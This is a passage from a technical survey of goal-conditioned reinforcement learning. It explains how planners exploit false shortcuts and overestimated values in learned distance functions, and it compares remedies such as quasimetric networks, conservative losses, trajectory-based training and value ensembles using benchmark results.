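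Opryshko and colleagues have the most direct evidence that raw learned distances mislead a search. When they removed their penalty on long edges and minimised the raw predicted distances, success on the stitching tasks fell significantly. They also measured how badly the distances violate the triangle inequality. In the corridor, the network predicts 38 steps from w1 to the goal directly but only 4 by way of w19, a violation of 34 steps. Violations averaged 575 to 588 steps across all the triplets of states they examined, but only 0.002 to 3.1 steps, depending on the agent, among triplets whose predicted distances were all below the penalty threshold. These figures show how much shorter a path can appear when a search combines inconsistent estimates, but they don't count false shortcuts, because a violation doesn't reveal which of the three distances is wrong.

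### More nodes mean more false shortcuts

A graph with N nodes has N(N − 1) ordered pairs. If the network wrongly predicts a short distance for one pair in 10,000, the number of false shortcuts grows as follows:

| Nodes | Ordered pairs | Expected false shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 3,998,000 | 400 |
| 4,000 | 15,996,000 | 1,600 |

Doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the number of false shortcuts. The network is right about 99.99% of the pairs in every row, so its accuracy would look excellent on any average measure. If the errors were independent, even an error rate of one in a million would give a graph of 1,000 nodes about a 63% chance of containing at least one false shortcut.

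Errors in the estimates are not independent in practice. If the network underestimates distances across one stretch of wall, many states on one side will look close to many states on the other. The number of false edges still quadruples when the nodes double, but most of them cross the same stretch of wall, so the count overstates how many different places in the maze produce false edges. Deleting a single false edge may also achieve little, because the search can use a neighbouring one instead.

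The number of correct short edges grows just as fast, but they can't compensate for the errors. Adding nodes to a graph never makes the shortest predicted route longer, because all the old routes are still there. At first the extra nodes help by letting the planner avoid detours that a sparse graph forced it to take. Once the predicted length has dropped to the true shortest distance, which is 40 steps in the corridor, any further reduction must come from an error.

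Whether this matters in a given maze depends on the error rate. Opryshko and colleagues varied the graph from 125 to 8,000 nodes and found that success kept rising with the number of nodes. Their penalty discourages edges with long predicted distances, but it does nothing about a 36-step edge that the network predicts to be 2 steps long. Errors that extreme must therefore have been rare in these mazes, or at least on the routes tested. When the researchers looked at failed attempts, they found that the base policy had usually got stuck or overshot near a waypoint, rather than been given an impossible route. They inspected the failures qualitatively and gave no counts, but the finding suggests that false shortcuts don't explain every failure of such a planner.

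### Why the shortest predicted length is biased

False shortcuts are large errors, but a search also favours underestimates when all the errors are small and average out to zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) described the equivalent effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the recommended alternative will on average turn out worse than its estimate.

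The same holds for routes, with a minimum in place of a maximum. Let L_r be the true length of route r and L̂_r its predicted length. Assume that the prediction for each edge is correct on average. A route's length is the sum of its edges, so the prediction for each route is then also correct on average. Let p be the route that the search picks and q the route that is truly shortest. Then:

- L̂_p ≤ L̂_q, because the search picked p.
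- L_p ≥ L_q, because q is truly shortest.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

L̂_p − L_p ≤ L̂_q − L_q.

The route q depends only on the true lengths, not the estimates, so the error on the right averages zero. The error on the left, for the route the search picked, therefore averages zero or less. This proof is the mirror image of one in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), and it does not require the errors to be independent or normally distributed.

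The argument fails for p because the choice of p depends on the errors. The search therefore adds its own bias to the maximisation bias left over from training.

Smith and Winkler calculated the average disappointment when all alternatives are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors of standard deviation σ. It is 0.85σ with 3 alternatives and 1.54σ with 10. The growth then slows, reaching about 3.2σ with 1,000 alternatives, but a graph contains far more routes than that. If the planner has three equivalent stored states at each of the corridor's 19 intermediate points, there are 3^19 routes, more than a billion, all 40 steps long.

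Suppose each edge's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a step. A greedy planner would always take whichever of the three next edges has the lowest estimate. Each choice would lower the predicted length by 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.42 steps on average, so 19 choices would lower it by 8, and the planner would predict about 32 steps for a 40-step trip. Dijkstra's algorithm compares whole routes, so its prediction would be no higher.

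The table lookup in the 2019 planner has the same structure. Eysenbach and colleagues compute the distance from s to g as the smaller of the direct prediction d(s, g) and

min over u, v of [ d(s, u) + D(u, v) + d(v, g) ],

where D(u, v) is the stored length of the shortest route between nodes u and v. With 1,000 nodes the minimum runs over a million combinations, and each D(u, v) is itself the result of a minimum.

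Assuming independent errors again overstates the bias. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good alternatives, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too favourable 75% of the time. If the errors always agree, that happens 50% of the time and the bias disappears. Two routes through the same doorway share the edges there, so an error in one of those edges affects both routes equally. Networks also tend to make similar errors for neighbouring states. Both effects make the real bias smaller than the 8 steps calculated above.

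### When the bias does no harm

A biased prediction does not always lead to a bad decision. In the corridor with three states at each point, the planner's prediction is off by 8 steps or more, but every route it could choose takes 40 steps. The error therefore does no harm unless something else depends on the prediction, such as a time limit or a choice between two goals.

The opposite case, where one alternative is clearly the best, is also harmless. Smith and Winkler simulated three alternatives whose true values are Δ apart, measured in standard deviations of the estimates. The disappointment figures below come from their *Correction* (2007), because an error in the simulation made the original figures too low.

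| Separation Δ | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

If each edge's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a step, the total error for a route of 20 edges has a standard deviation of √20 × 0.5, or about 2.2 steps. If a maze has three separate routes of 40, 47 and 54 steps, the planner will pick the shortest about 98% of the time. When it picks wrongly, the route it chooses will usually not be much longer than the shortest.

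*Planner-Admissible Graph-PDE Value Extensions for Sparse Goal-Conditioned Planning* (2026) makes this idea precise for a planner that repeatedly moves to the neighbouring node with the lowest sum of edge length and estimated remaining distance. The planner is certain to reach the goal if the estimation errors are small enough relative to the gap between the best next node and the alternatives. This only has to hold along the path the planner takes. In the corridor, the total for stepping forward is 4 steps lower than the total for stepping back, so errors of less than 2 steps in each estimate can't reverse the choice.

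That guarantee takes the graph's edges as given and allows errors only in the remaining distances, so it doesn't protect against an edge through a wall. The false edge in the corridor is wrong by 34 steps, an error that ordinary noise of half a step per edge would essentially never produce. Rare, extreme underestimates cause the damage, and a shortest-path search tends to select them.

Smith and Winkler propose that the analyst combine each estimate with a prior expectation and rank the alternatives by the result, which removes the bias if the prior is right. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst has to get these probability distributions from somewhere. A planner has a further difficulty, because a correction based only on predicted length treats all 2-step edges alike. Suppose the planner knows that 0.5% of the edges predicted at 2 steps really take 36. The expected length of an edge predicted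 at 2 steps is then 0.995 × 2 + 0.005 × 36 = 2.17 steps. This correction gives the false route in the corridor a length of 6.5 steps and the real one 43.4, so the planner still chooses the route through the wall. It needs evidence that singles out the suspicious edges, such as disagreement between several networks, which is the subject of "Using an ensemble of value networks".

### Trajectory optimisation with a learned final value

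Graph search is not the only kind of planner that exploits errors in a value function. In model predictive control, the agent uses a model of the environment to predict what would happen under many short sequences of actions. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. TD-MPC2, a widely used method of this type, learns both the model and the value function. It scores a sequence of H actions by

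r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V̂(z_H),

where the rewards r_h are predictions of the model and V̂(z_H) is the learned value of the last predicted state z_H. This final term stands for everything that happens after the planner stops looking ahead.

The planner samples action sequences at random, shifts its sampling towards those with high scores, and repeats. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual settings as H = 3 with 512 samples and 6 rounds, or about 3,000 sequences for each action. Because the planner favours the sequences with the highest scores, the optimizer's curse applies here too.

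A graph route adds up many learned distances, and one false edge is enough to invalidate it, while a trajectory uses only one learned value, at the end. However, the graph's nodes are states that the agent visited, whereas z_H is a prediction and may not correspond to any state in the data.

In the U-shaped corridor, both planners fail at the same spot, w1. The trajectory optimiser fails there even with a perfect model, which never predicts a path through the wall, if its values match the graph's distances, including the false edge. With a reward of −1 per step, all sequences that don't reach the goal within H steps receive the same total reward, so only the final value distinguishes them. The predicted distance to the goal is 4 steps at w1 and rises as the agent moves down the corridor, so the planner selects sequences that stay at w1. It would need a horizon of more than 34 steps to find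 that continuing down the corridor is better.

A longer horizon makes the planner less sensitive to value errors. Lin and colleagues compare bounds on the worst-case loss when every value estimate is within ξ of the truth. The bound is 2γξ / (1 − γ) for an agent that acts greedily on its values, and 2γ^H ξ / (1 − γ^H) for a planner with horizon H and a perfect model. At γ = 0.99, the bounds are 198ξ for the greedy agent and about 65ξ for a planner with H = 3. With an imperfect model, prediction errors add up as H grows, which limits how far ahead the planner can usefully look.

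Lin and colleagues also measured the error in TD-MPC2's values. They compared the network's value estimates for the starting states with the average discounted return over 100 episodes in which the agent followed its learned policy without the planner. On Hopper-Stand, a task with 4 action dimensions, the estimates were 15% too high. On Dog-Trot, which has 36, the error was 231%. For a simulated humanoid with 61 action dimensions, the error was 746% on the sliding task and 2,159% on the running task, so the estimate for running was more than 20 times the true return. These figures are averages over three training runs.

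According to Lin and colleagues, the value estimates go wrong because the planner chooses the actions that go into the replay buffer, while the value function's training targets are computed as if the learned policy would choose the next action. When the planner and the policy choose differently, the targets rely on the values of actions that the agent seldom tries, so errors in those values go uncorrected. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) gives the same explanation.

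A toy example shows how good planning can hide a bad value estimate. A small graph has two end states, and the network overrates the worse one. Starting from the left, the planner looks one step ahead, finds the true reward of the better end state and goes there, so it never visits the overrated state and never corrects its value. Starting from the right, the planner can't search far enough ahead and heads for the overrated state. An agent that followed its value estimates without planning would have gone to that state right away, received less reward than predicted and corrected the estimate.

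To reduce the overestimation, the researchers trained the policy to stay close to the planner's recorded actions. This greatly reduced it on all four tasks and more than doubled the average return on HumanoidBench, the benchmark that includes the two humanoid tasks. But the researchers measured errors in the learned policy's values at starting states, not at the end states that the planner chose. The measurements show that the planner works with badly inflated values, but not how much of the poor performance comes from the planner selecting the most inflated ones.

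Planning during training can also improve the values. In an experiment in *Dream-MPC* (2026), TD-MPC2 trained without its planner greatly underestimated the values and predicted almost the same value for every episode, apparently because it had never seen actions that led to high returns. The planner's random sampling helps the agent find such actions, but not when the agent plans over a fixed dataset.

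Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, tested the planner's use of the final value more directly. Their method lowers a trajectory's final value when several value networks give conflicting estimates of it, but leaves the networks' training targets unchanged. Without this penalty, the average return fell from 466 to 296 on a hurdle-running task and from 387 to 206 on a difficult balancing task, and the success rate fell from 19% to zero on both. This supports the idea that the planner was selecting trajectories with unreliable final values, but each average covers only three training runs, and the standard deviations with the penalty were 200 and 255. The penalty also changes which experience the agent collects, so part of the gain may come from better training data.

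## Training a value function with fewer false shortcuts

A search can select a false shortcut only if the value function contains one. Researchers have tried to prevent these errors by changing the network's output, the goals used in training, the loss, the architecture or the update rule. Few of them count false shortcuts in their experiments. Most report how often the agent reached its goal, which also depends on the policy, so a higher success rate is only indirect evidence that the distance estimates improved.

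### A bin for "N steps or more"

With a reward of −1 per step and no discount, an unreachable goal is infinitely far away. Suppose the agent is in a closed room, the goal is outside, and the network initially predicts a distance of 1 from every state in the room. Each update sets a state's distance to one more than the next state's. The estimates rise to 2, 3, 4 and so on without converging, so their final value depends only on when training stops.

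The distance bins of Eysenbach and colleagues avoid this. Let p_i be the predicted probability that the goal is i steps away, with p_N covering N steps or more. At the goal, the training target is (1, 0, …, 0). Anywhere else it is

(0, p_0, p_1, …, p_(N−2), p_(N−1) + p_N),

where the probabilities are the network's own predictions for the next state. The last bin collects whatever the shift would push off the end.

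In the closed room with N = 4, the initial prediction (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) after one update and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) after three. Further updates don't change it, so the network has a stable way to represent "unreachable".

Eysenbach and colleagues also tried clipping ordinary values to a fixed range, but found those networks hard to train. Without bins, their planner did worse than random on the image-navigation task, so undiscounted learning with an ordinary output failed there. Other planners may not need bins, because discounting also keeps the values finite, and the graph search of Opryshko and colleagues works well with discounted agents.

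*GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) also bounds the network's output, in this case between 0 and 1. The value is the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps until the agent reaches the goal. If each step had a probability of 1 − γ of ending the episode, this value would be the probability of reaching the goal before the episode ended. The value is 0 for an unreachable goal.

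These outputs let the network represent a long distance, but don't ensure that it learns one. The shift happens only for pairs sampled in training, so if training never pairs a state with a goal on the other side of a wall, the network can still put all its probability on 2 steps. A single uncorrected error can also make the estimates wrong throughout the closed room. Because the updates follow the action that looks best, the other states in the room would settle at a few steps more than the false distance instead of moving to the last bin.

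### Negative examples

Offline methods usually draw each training goal from a mixture of the current state, later states on the same trajectory, and random states from the whole dataset. A random goal works as a mild negative example. The recorded step doesn't reach it, so the training target is one step more than the estimated distance from the next state. Repeated updates raise the estimate until a chain of recorded steps to the goal limits it. This doesn't help at the end of a trajectory, which has no recorded next state.

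Chowdhury and colleagues found that random goals helped greatly when training a value function, although earlier results with random goals, some of which concerned policies, were discouraging. Their method draws half of its goals from the whole dataset. When they drew every goal from the state's own trajectory instead, success fell sharply on every task in the ablation, by up to 60.6 points on deterministic tasks and 20.1 on stochastic ones. This also removed the one-step training target that the method uses for random goals, so the drop reflects both changes.

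A stronger remedy is to train on goals that are known to be unreachable. *Hierarchical Planning Through Goal-Conditioned Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) did this for a planner that proposes images as subgoals for a simulated car. A generative network compresses each image into a short code and turns codes back into images. With a fixed probability, the researchers added noise to the code of a later state on the trajectory and used the resulting distorted image as the goal. No trajectory in the dataset had reached that image, so its reward was always negative. Training lowered its value, and the planner learned to avoid such subgoals.

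They tested the idea at a roundabout in the CARLA driving simulator, with two datasets and four planning horizons. A score of 0 matches a random driver and 100 matches the expert. The noisy goals raised the score in seven of the eight settings, by 0.5 to 6.3 points, and lowered it by 0.6 in the eighth. Every difference is smaller than one standard deviation across the five random seeds. The horizon affects only planning, so the four settings for each dataset probably used the same trained networks, which makes the consistent direction weak evidence of a benefit.

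Distorted images also differ from the false shortcuts in a graph, because both ends of a false shortcut are real, recorded states. A pair of real states on opposite sides of a wall would be a more useful negative example, but the dataset has no labels for such pairs.

A network trained to treat every pair of states without a common trajectory as unreachable would have few false shortcuts, but it would also lose the connections that stitching needs. Nearly all random pairs come from different trajectories, and in a connected maze the agent could travel between almost all of them. Li and colleagues reduce this risk by making the penalty proportional to the distance between the state the agent reached and the altered goal, so the penalty is small when the noise barely changes the goal.

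### Conservative and expectile losses

Offline learning has two standard defences against overestimated actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the squared error between Q and its Bellman target. With a goal as input, the penalty for a recorded state s and action a is

α · [ log Σ over a′ of exp Q(s, a′, g) − Q(s, a, g) ],

where α sets its strength. The first term is close to the highest value among all actions. Minimising the penalty therefore lowers the highest values and raises the value of the recorded action.

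Suppose the network estimates that four actions are 44, 38, 41 and 37 steps from the goal, so their Q values are −44, −38, −41 and −37. The first term lowers each value in proportion to exp Q, so about 72% of the reduction falls on the action at 37 steps and 27% on the one at 38. This counters maximisation bias because the actions that look best receive almost all of the correction.

The penalty does nothing, however, if the values for a pair (s, g) are too high by the same amount for every action, because this raises both terms equally and leaves their difference unchanged. If the network predicts that a goal behind a wall is 2 steps away whichever action the agent takes, the penalty does not correct that distance. A planner uses the overall level of the values as the length of an edge. Li and colleagues trained their agent with CQL and also added the noisy goals, because they considered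 unfamiliar goals a separate problem.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), the basis of GCIQL and HIQL, never evaluates an unrecorded action. In its goal-conditioned form, it trains two functions by minimising the averages of

- L_κ( Q(s, a, g) − V(s, g) ), to train V, and
- ( r + γV(s′, g) − Q(s, a, g) )², to train Q.

The expectile loss L_κ(u) is κu² when u is positive and (1 − κ)u² when u is negative. With κ above 0.5, it penalizes underestimates more than overestimates of the same size, so V moves towards the better outcomes in the data. Suppose half of the recorded actions at a state lead to the goal in 10 steps and the other half in 40. With κ = 0.5, V corresponds to the average of 25 steps. This falls to 19 steps with κ = 0.7 and 13 with κ = 0.9, which is close to the 10 steps of the best action.

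But g can still come from another trajectory, which makes V(s′, g) an extrapolation. For example, the loss might use a recorded step from w1 towards w2 in the U-shaped corridor, with w19 as the goal. If the network wrongly estimates that the next state is 3 steps from w19, the target for w1 is 4 steps, while the true distance is 36. This creates a false shortcut even though the loss uses only recorded actions. Training can correct it only by also updating the states farther down the corridor with w19 as the goal.

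A conservative loss for distances has to penalise suspicious goals as well as suspicious actions. CGCIVL (2025) lowers the overestimated values that arise when the agent stitches different trajectories together. It did much better than HIQL on some of the stitching tasks in the comparison at the end of this section.

### Quasimetric networks

The losses above don't make the distances for different pairs consistent with one another, but requiring the learned distance to be a quasimetric does. A quasimetric is a function d(s, g) that is never negative, is zero when s = g and satisfies the triangle inequality. Unlike an ordinary distance, d(s, g) can differ from d(g, s). True shortest-path lengths have all of these properties, and researchers have designed networks whose outputs always have them too.

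Kang and colleagues describe two designs. The metric residual network adds a symmetric distance to an asymmetric one. A simple asymmetric distance is max(0, h(s) − h(g)), where h assigns each state a number, like a height. The distance is the difference in height when going down and zero when going up. This satisfies the triangle inequality because a detour never reduces the total descent. The interval quasimetric embedding turns the two states into a set of intervals and measures the length they cover together.

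Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL; Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) trains such a network to make the average distance between random pairs of states as large as possible while keeping the distance across each recorded step at 1 or less. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) explains why these short-range limits are enough. By the triangle inequality, d(s, g) can't exceed the length of any route from s to g made of recorded steps, even if the steps come from different trajectories. In a deterministic environment, raising d(s, g) to this limit gives the length of the shortest route in the data.

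QRL also increases the estimated distance between pairs of states without data until a recorded route or the network's smoothness limits it. This fits the maps by Kang and colleagues, in which QRL's values followed the corridors.

The triangle inequality alone doesn't guarantee correct distances. *NFTR* (2026) notes that a quasimetric network satisfies it before any training. Three states in the U-shaped corridor show what it can and can't do. An ordinary network predicts 2 steps from w1 to w19 through the wall, 2 steps from w19 to the goal w20, and 38 steps from w1 to w20. The last distance is far longer than the other two combined. If the middle distance stays at 2, a quasimetric network has two ways to remove the contradiction:

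- It can raise the distance from w1 to w19 to at least 36 steps, which removes the false shortcut.
- It can lower the distance from w1 to w20 to at most 4 steps, which makes a correct estimate wrong.

The training data determine which of these happens. If the network keeps the false distance of 2, then for any two states x and y,

d(x, y) ≤ d(x, w1) + 2 + d(w19, y).

The corridor's 21 nodes form 210 forward pairs. The false distance for one pair forces the distances for 63 of the other 209 to be too short as well. A shortest-path search over an ordinary network's distances would combine the same edges, so the planner's route won't necessarily get worse. But the false distance no longer contradicts the others, and that contradiction could have exposed the error. This matters for the measurements in "Testing whether the distances can be trusted".

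Randomness creates such false distances. Some OGBench mazes contain teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. If a recorded agent landed at a useful exit by chance, QRL treats the jump as a step the agent can always take, and the triangle inequality spreads this error to other pairs of states. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that QRL's success rate in the PointMaze with teleporters was 4% with navigate data, compared with 18% for HIQL and 24% for GCIQL. In the large PointMaze without teleporters, QRL's success rate was 86%, the highest of the three.

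Multistep quasimetric estimation (2025) changes the target used to train the quasimetric. It counts a random number of recorded steps and adds the estimated distance from the last state to the goal, so the target relies on fewer of the network's own estimates. The method generalises better to long routes, but according to *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) it can be sensitive when the true values don't have the assumed quasimetric structure.

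*Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead limits how fast the distance may change as the state changes. Under its assumptions, the learned distances err on the long side, probably by no more than a small factor, which is safer for a planner than erring on the short side. But the analysis also assumes that the true distance varies smoothly with the state. This may not hold near a thin wall, where the distance can change by dozens of steps between two positions that almost touch.

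### Learning from complete trajectories

The simplest way to avoid copied errors is to train on the number of steps a trajectory took. Monte Carlo regression takes two states on the same trajectory, at steps i and j, and trains Q(s_i, a_i, s_j) towards γ^(j−i). The target contains no estimates, but the recorded agent may have taken a detour, so the distance describes that agent's behaviour and may be longer than the shortest route.

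Semi-parametric topological memory, the closest competitor in the 2019 test, learned whether two states were close for an agent that moved at random. Eysenbach and colleagues measured how well each method's distances predicted whether the policy would reach a goal. Their own distances scored 22% higher on the area under the precision-recall curve.

Contrastive learning also uses complete trajectories. Its network learns which goals tend to follow which state-action pairs. Take a batch of B pairs (s_i, a_i), each with a goal g_i that its own trajectory reached later. With a score f, the loss is the average over i of

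−log [ exp f(s_i, a_i, g_i) / Σ over j of exp f(s_j, a_j, g_i) ].

For each goal, the model has to pick out the state-action pair that preceded it from the B candidates. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which one network maps the state and action to a point, another maps the goal to a point, and the score f is minus the distance between the two points.

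The other pairs in the batch are negative examples, so training pushes states away from goals that their trajectories didn't reach. This discourages false shortcuts, but it also pushes states away from many goals that are reachable. In the large AntMaze, the success rate of the contrastive method CRL falls from 83% with navigate data to 11% with stitch data. The drop is much smaller for HIQL, which can connect trajectories by training on its own estimates.

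A planner also has to compare distances to different goals, but the loss above compares only different states for the same goal, so adding a constant to all the scores for one goal doesn't change the loss. In practice, extra regularisation and the choice of score limit how much the scores can shift in this way. A 2024 method uses contrastive features to derive a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality even when the environment is random.

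Swaminathan and colleagues found that the learned points can also help a policy. They gave the policy the direction and distance to its target in the learned space instead of the target's raw coordinates, and chose previously visited states as targets while collecting data. The policy succeeded more often than CRL on seven of nine simulated tasks, but the 95% confidence intervals were clearly separate on only three of those. CRL did better by a similarly clear margin on a task where a robot moves a ball. These agents explored for themselves, so their results aren't comparable with the offline ones.

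### Building long distances from shorter ones

Training on one step at a time carries information slowly. A goal 3,000 steps away needs up to 3,000 updates in sequence, and each one can add an error. Divide-and-conquer learning joins two shorter distances instead:

d(s, g) ← min over w of [ d(s, w) + d(w, g) ].

If the network's estimates are accurate for all distances up to 1 step, one round makes them accurate up to 2, the next up to 4, and 12 rounds are enough for 3,000. With V = γ^d, the same rule becomes V(s, g) ← max over w of V(s, w) · V(w, g).

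This moves the planner's problem into training. The minimum is taken over every intermediate state, so a single distance that is too short can determine the target. To prevent this, *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) requires the intermediate state to lie between s and g on the same recorded trajectory, and replaces the strict maximum over values with an expectile loss (κ = 0.7). Drawing the intermediate states at random instead reduced performance substantially.

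Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, under this restriction, Transitive RL never trains the value of a pair of states that don't share a trajectory. Most pairs of nodes in a planner's graph are of this kind. In a table, these pairs would keep their initial values, while in a network their values change only through generalisation from other pairs.

The method also assumes that the agent can repeat any recorded step at will. Chowdhury and colleagues give an example with a teleporter that is equally likely to lead to a place one step from the goal or a place ten steps from it. The rule converges to a distance of 2 steps from the start to the goal, which is correct only if the teleporter leads to the closer place. At γ = 0.99 the correct value corresponds to 6.4 steps, and more data doesn't correct the error.

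The GTRL method adds a one-step target based on the next recorded action. Pairs on different trajectories use only this target, and the network learns its average instead of favouring the best outcomes. Pairs on the same trajectory use the larger of the one-step value and the joined value. GTRL also gives less weight to goals that the agent reached only because a random step happened to help.

GTRL therefore trains on pairs that Transitive RL leaves out, but it still has to build up their distances one step at a time. When values are stored in a table, its result is guaranteed only to lie between the value of the behaviour that produced the data and the value of the luckiest possible route. Distances can still be too short in a random environment, and too long where the recorded agent took detours.

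### Success rates and seed variation

Bae and colleagues compare several of these methods on OGBench. They took published results where available and ran the remaining tests themselves. The table shows average AntMaze success rates in per cent, with standard deviations across five seeds. TMD is a quasimetric method from 2025.

| Maze and data | HIQL | QRL | CRL | TMD | CGCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
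| Large, navigate | 91 ± 2 | 75 ± 6 | 83 ± 4 | 82 ± 2 | 91 ± 2 |
| Large, stitch | 67 ± 5 | 18 ± 2 | 11 ± 2 | 37 ± 3 | 79 ± 3 |
| Large, explore | 4 ± 5 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 6 ± 5 |
| Giant, navigate | 65 ± 5 | 14 ± 3 | 16 ± 3 | 1 ± 1 | 73 ± 5 |
| Giant, stitch | 2 ± 2 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 3 ± 1 | 36 ± 7 |
| Teleport, navigate | 42 ± 3 | 35 ± 5 | 53 ± 2 | 27 ± 12 | 29 ± 13 |

CGCIVL's advantage over HIQL with stitch data is much larger than the variation between seeds, especially in the giant maze. Its 8-point lead in the giant maze with navigate data is less certain because the one-standard-deviation ranges overlap. The two methods are equal in the large maze with navigate data, and their difference with explore data is not meaningful. TMD and CRL are also indistinguishable in the large maze with navigate data, but TMD is clearly better with stitch data. In the teleport maze, CRL leads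 HIQL by more than the variation between seeds, but the results for TMD and CGCIVL vary too much to rank those two.

Chowdhury and colleagues used a version of the benchmark in which the goal consists only of the relevant coordinates, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with the others. Over five stitching tasks, GTRL averaged 35.2%, QRL 24.8% and Transitive RL 9.8%. Transitive RL's low score is expected given the missing training pairs. QRL reached 84 ± 15% in the large PointMaze, where no other method scored above 34%.

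With navigate data, GTRL beat Transitive RL by 18 to 46 points in four mazes. Its gains over CRL were smaller. GTRL reached 87 ± 1% to CRL's 85 ± 7% in the large AntMaze and 75 ± 4% to 72 ± 5% in the medium HumanoidMaze, but both differences are within seed variation. In the large HumanoidMaze, GTRL reached 41 ± 9% to CRL's 28 ± 5%, which is a more convincing difference, though it is based on only four seeds.

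The ranking of methods changes again with much larger datasets. Park, Oberai and colleagues trained on a billion transitions in the giant HumanoidMaze. Transitive RL reached 79 ± 2% and Monte Carlo regression 79 ± 4%, so joining short distances had no advantage over learning from complete trajectories in this maze. One-step learning and QRL reached 3% each, and CRL reached 62 ± 42%, a spread that would fit three successful runs and one complete failure. Joining short distances did help in a button puzzle for a robot arm, where Transitive RL solved 97 ± 1% and Monte Carlo regression 47 ± 7%.

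Results also vary more between papers than the variation across seeds suggests. In the large PointMaze with navigate data, QRL scores 86 ± 9% in Bae and colleagues' table but 7 ± 7% in Chowdhury and colleagues'. The state and the goal are both two coordinates in this maze, so the different goal format can't explain the gap. The cause must be something else in the set-up, such as the implementation or its settings. Small differences between methods from separate papers are therefore not reliable.

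Two methods in Bae and colleagues' comparison learn values and also search a graph. Both reached 88% in the giant AntMaze with stitch data, compared with 36% for the best method without a graph. One of the two, Bae and colleagues' own method, trains its values only on short trajectory segments (see "Planning with uncertain edges and repairing the graph").

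## Using an ensemble of value networks

A single value network estimates a distance for every pair of states but doesn't indicate which estimates are supported by training data. An ensemble of value networks, trained separately on the same task, can indicate this. If the networks give very different distances for a pair, training probably didn't cover that pair. If they agree, the distance may be right, or they may all be wrong in the same way.

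### Why the networks disagree

Each network starts with its own random weights, so the networks initially give different distances for every pair. Training moves their outputs towards similar targets on the pairs in the data. On other pairs, a network's output depends on how it generalises, which depends partly on its starting weights. The spread between the networks' outputs therefore approximates epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to missing data.

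*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon et al., 2021) measured this spread for ten networks trained on recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Throughout training, the spread was larger for random actions than for the actions of the policy that had recorded the data. The experiment did not involve goals, but a planner relies on the same effect for unfamiliar pairs (s, g).

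The distance bins of Eysenbach and colleagues also express uncertainty, but of a different kind. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the difference with a fair coin. A network that learns the distribution of outcomes ends up giving half its probability to heads and half to tails, and more flips don't change this. But uncertainty about the coin's bias shrinks with more flips. Similarly, a network that splits its probability between a distance of 2 steps and a distance of 20 may have learned exactly how a random teleporter behaves.

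Dropout, which switches off random units to get several predictions from one network, is a poor substitute too. Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating every training example doesn't change the spread of these predictions, so the spread can't show how much data the network has seen.

### Rules for combining distances

The planner needs one length per edge, so it has to combine the K networks' predictions d_1, …, d_K. For example, the false edge in the U-shaped corridor crosses a wall between two states that are really 36 steps apart. Suppose three networks predict 2, 2 and 20 steps for this edge, and the cutoff is 3.

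| Rule | Combined distance | False edge |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 | kept |
| Median | 2 | kept |
| Mean, μ | 8 | removed |
| Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, μ + βσ, with β = 1 | 16.5 | removed |
| Maximum | 20 | removed |

Taking the minimum of the networks' distance estimates is the worst choice for a planner, because an underestimate by any one network is enough to create a false shortcut, and each added network creates more of these shortcuts. The median keeps a false shortcut when most of the networks underestimate the distance, and the maximum keeps one only when all of them do. Papers that combine values instead of distances call this last rule the minimum, because a low value means a long distance.

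Taking the maximum also removes real edges if the ensemble is large. Suppose an edge is really 2 steps long and each network's prediction has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of half a step. The maximum is then 2.4 steps on average with 3 networks, but 3.2 with 64, which is beyond the cutoff. An and colleagues point out that taking the most pessimistic prediction is similar to adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean distance, and that this multiple grows with the number of networks. Setting the multiple β directly lets the designer choose the amount of caution separately from the number of networks.

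Averaging also reduces small errors everywhere. If the three networks' errors are independent, the noise per edge falls from 0.5 to 0.29 steps. In the earlier example with three equivalent states at each point of the corridor, this would reduce the greedy planner's bias from 8 steps to 4.6.

### The ensemble tests of 2019

Eysenbach and colleagues trained three networks with separate weights on the same data with the same loss. In the image-navigation task, the ensemble increased success by 10 to 20% for goals at least 10 steps away. They had expected the largest gains at these distances because the ensemble was meant to correct predictions for distant pairs. They call ensembles crucial for search on image tasks, which is a strong word for a gain this size. The test also doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing false shortcuts and how much from averaging out smaller errors.

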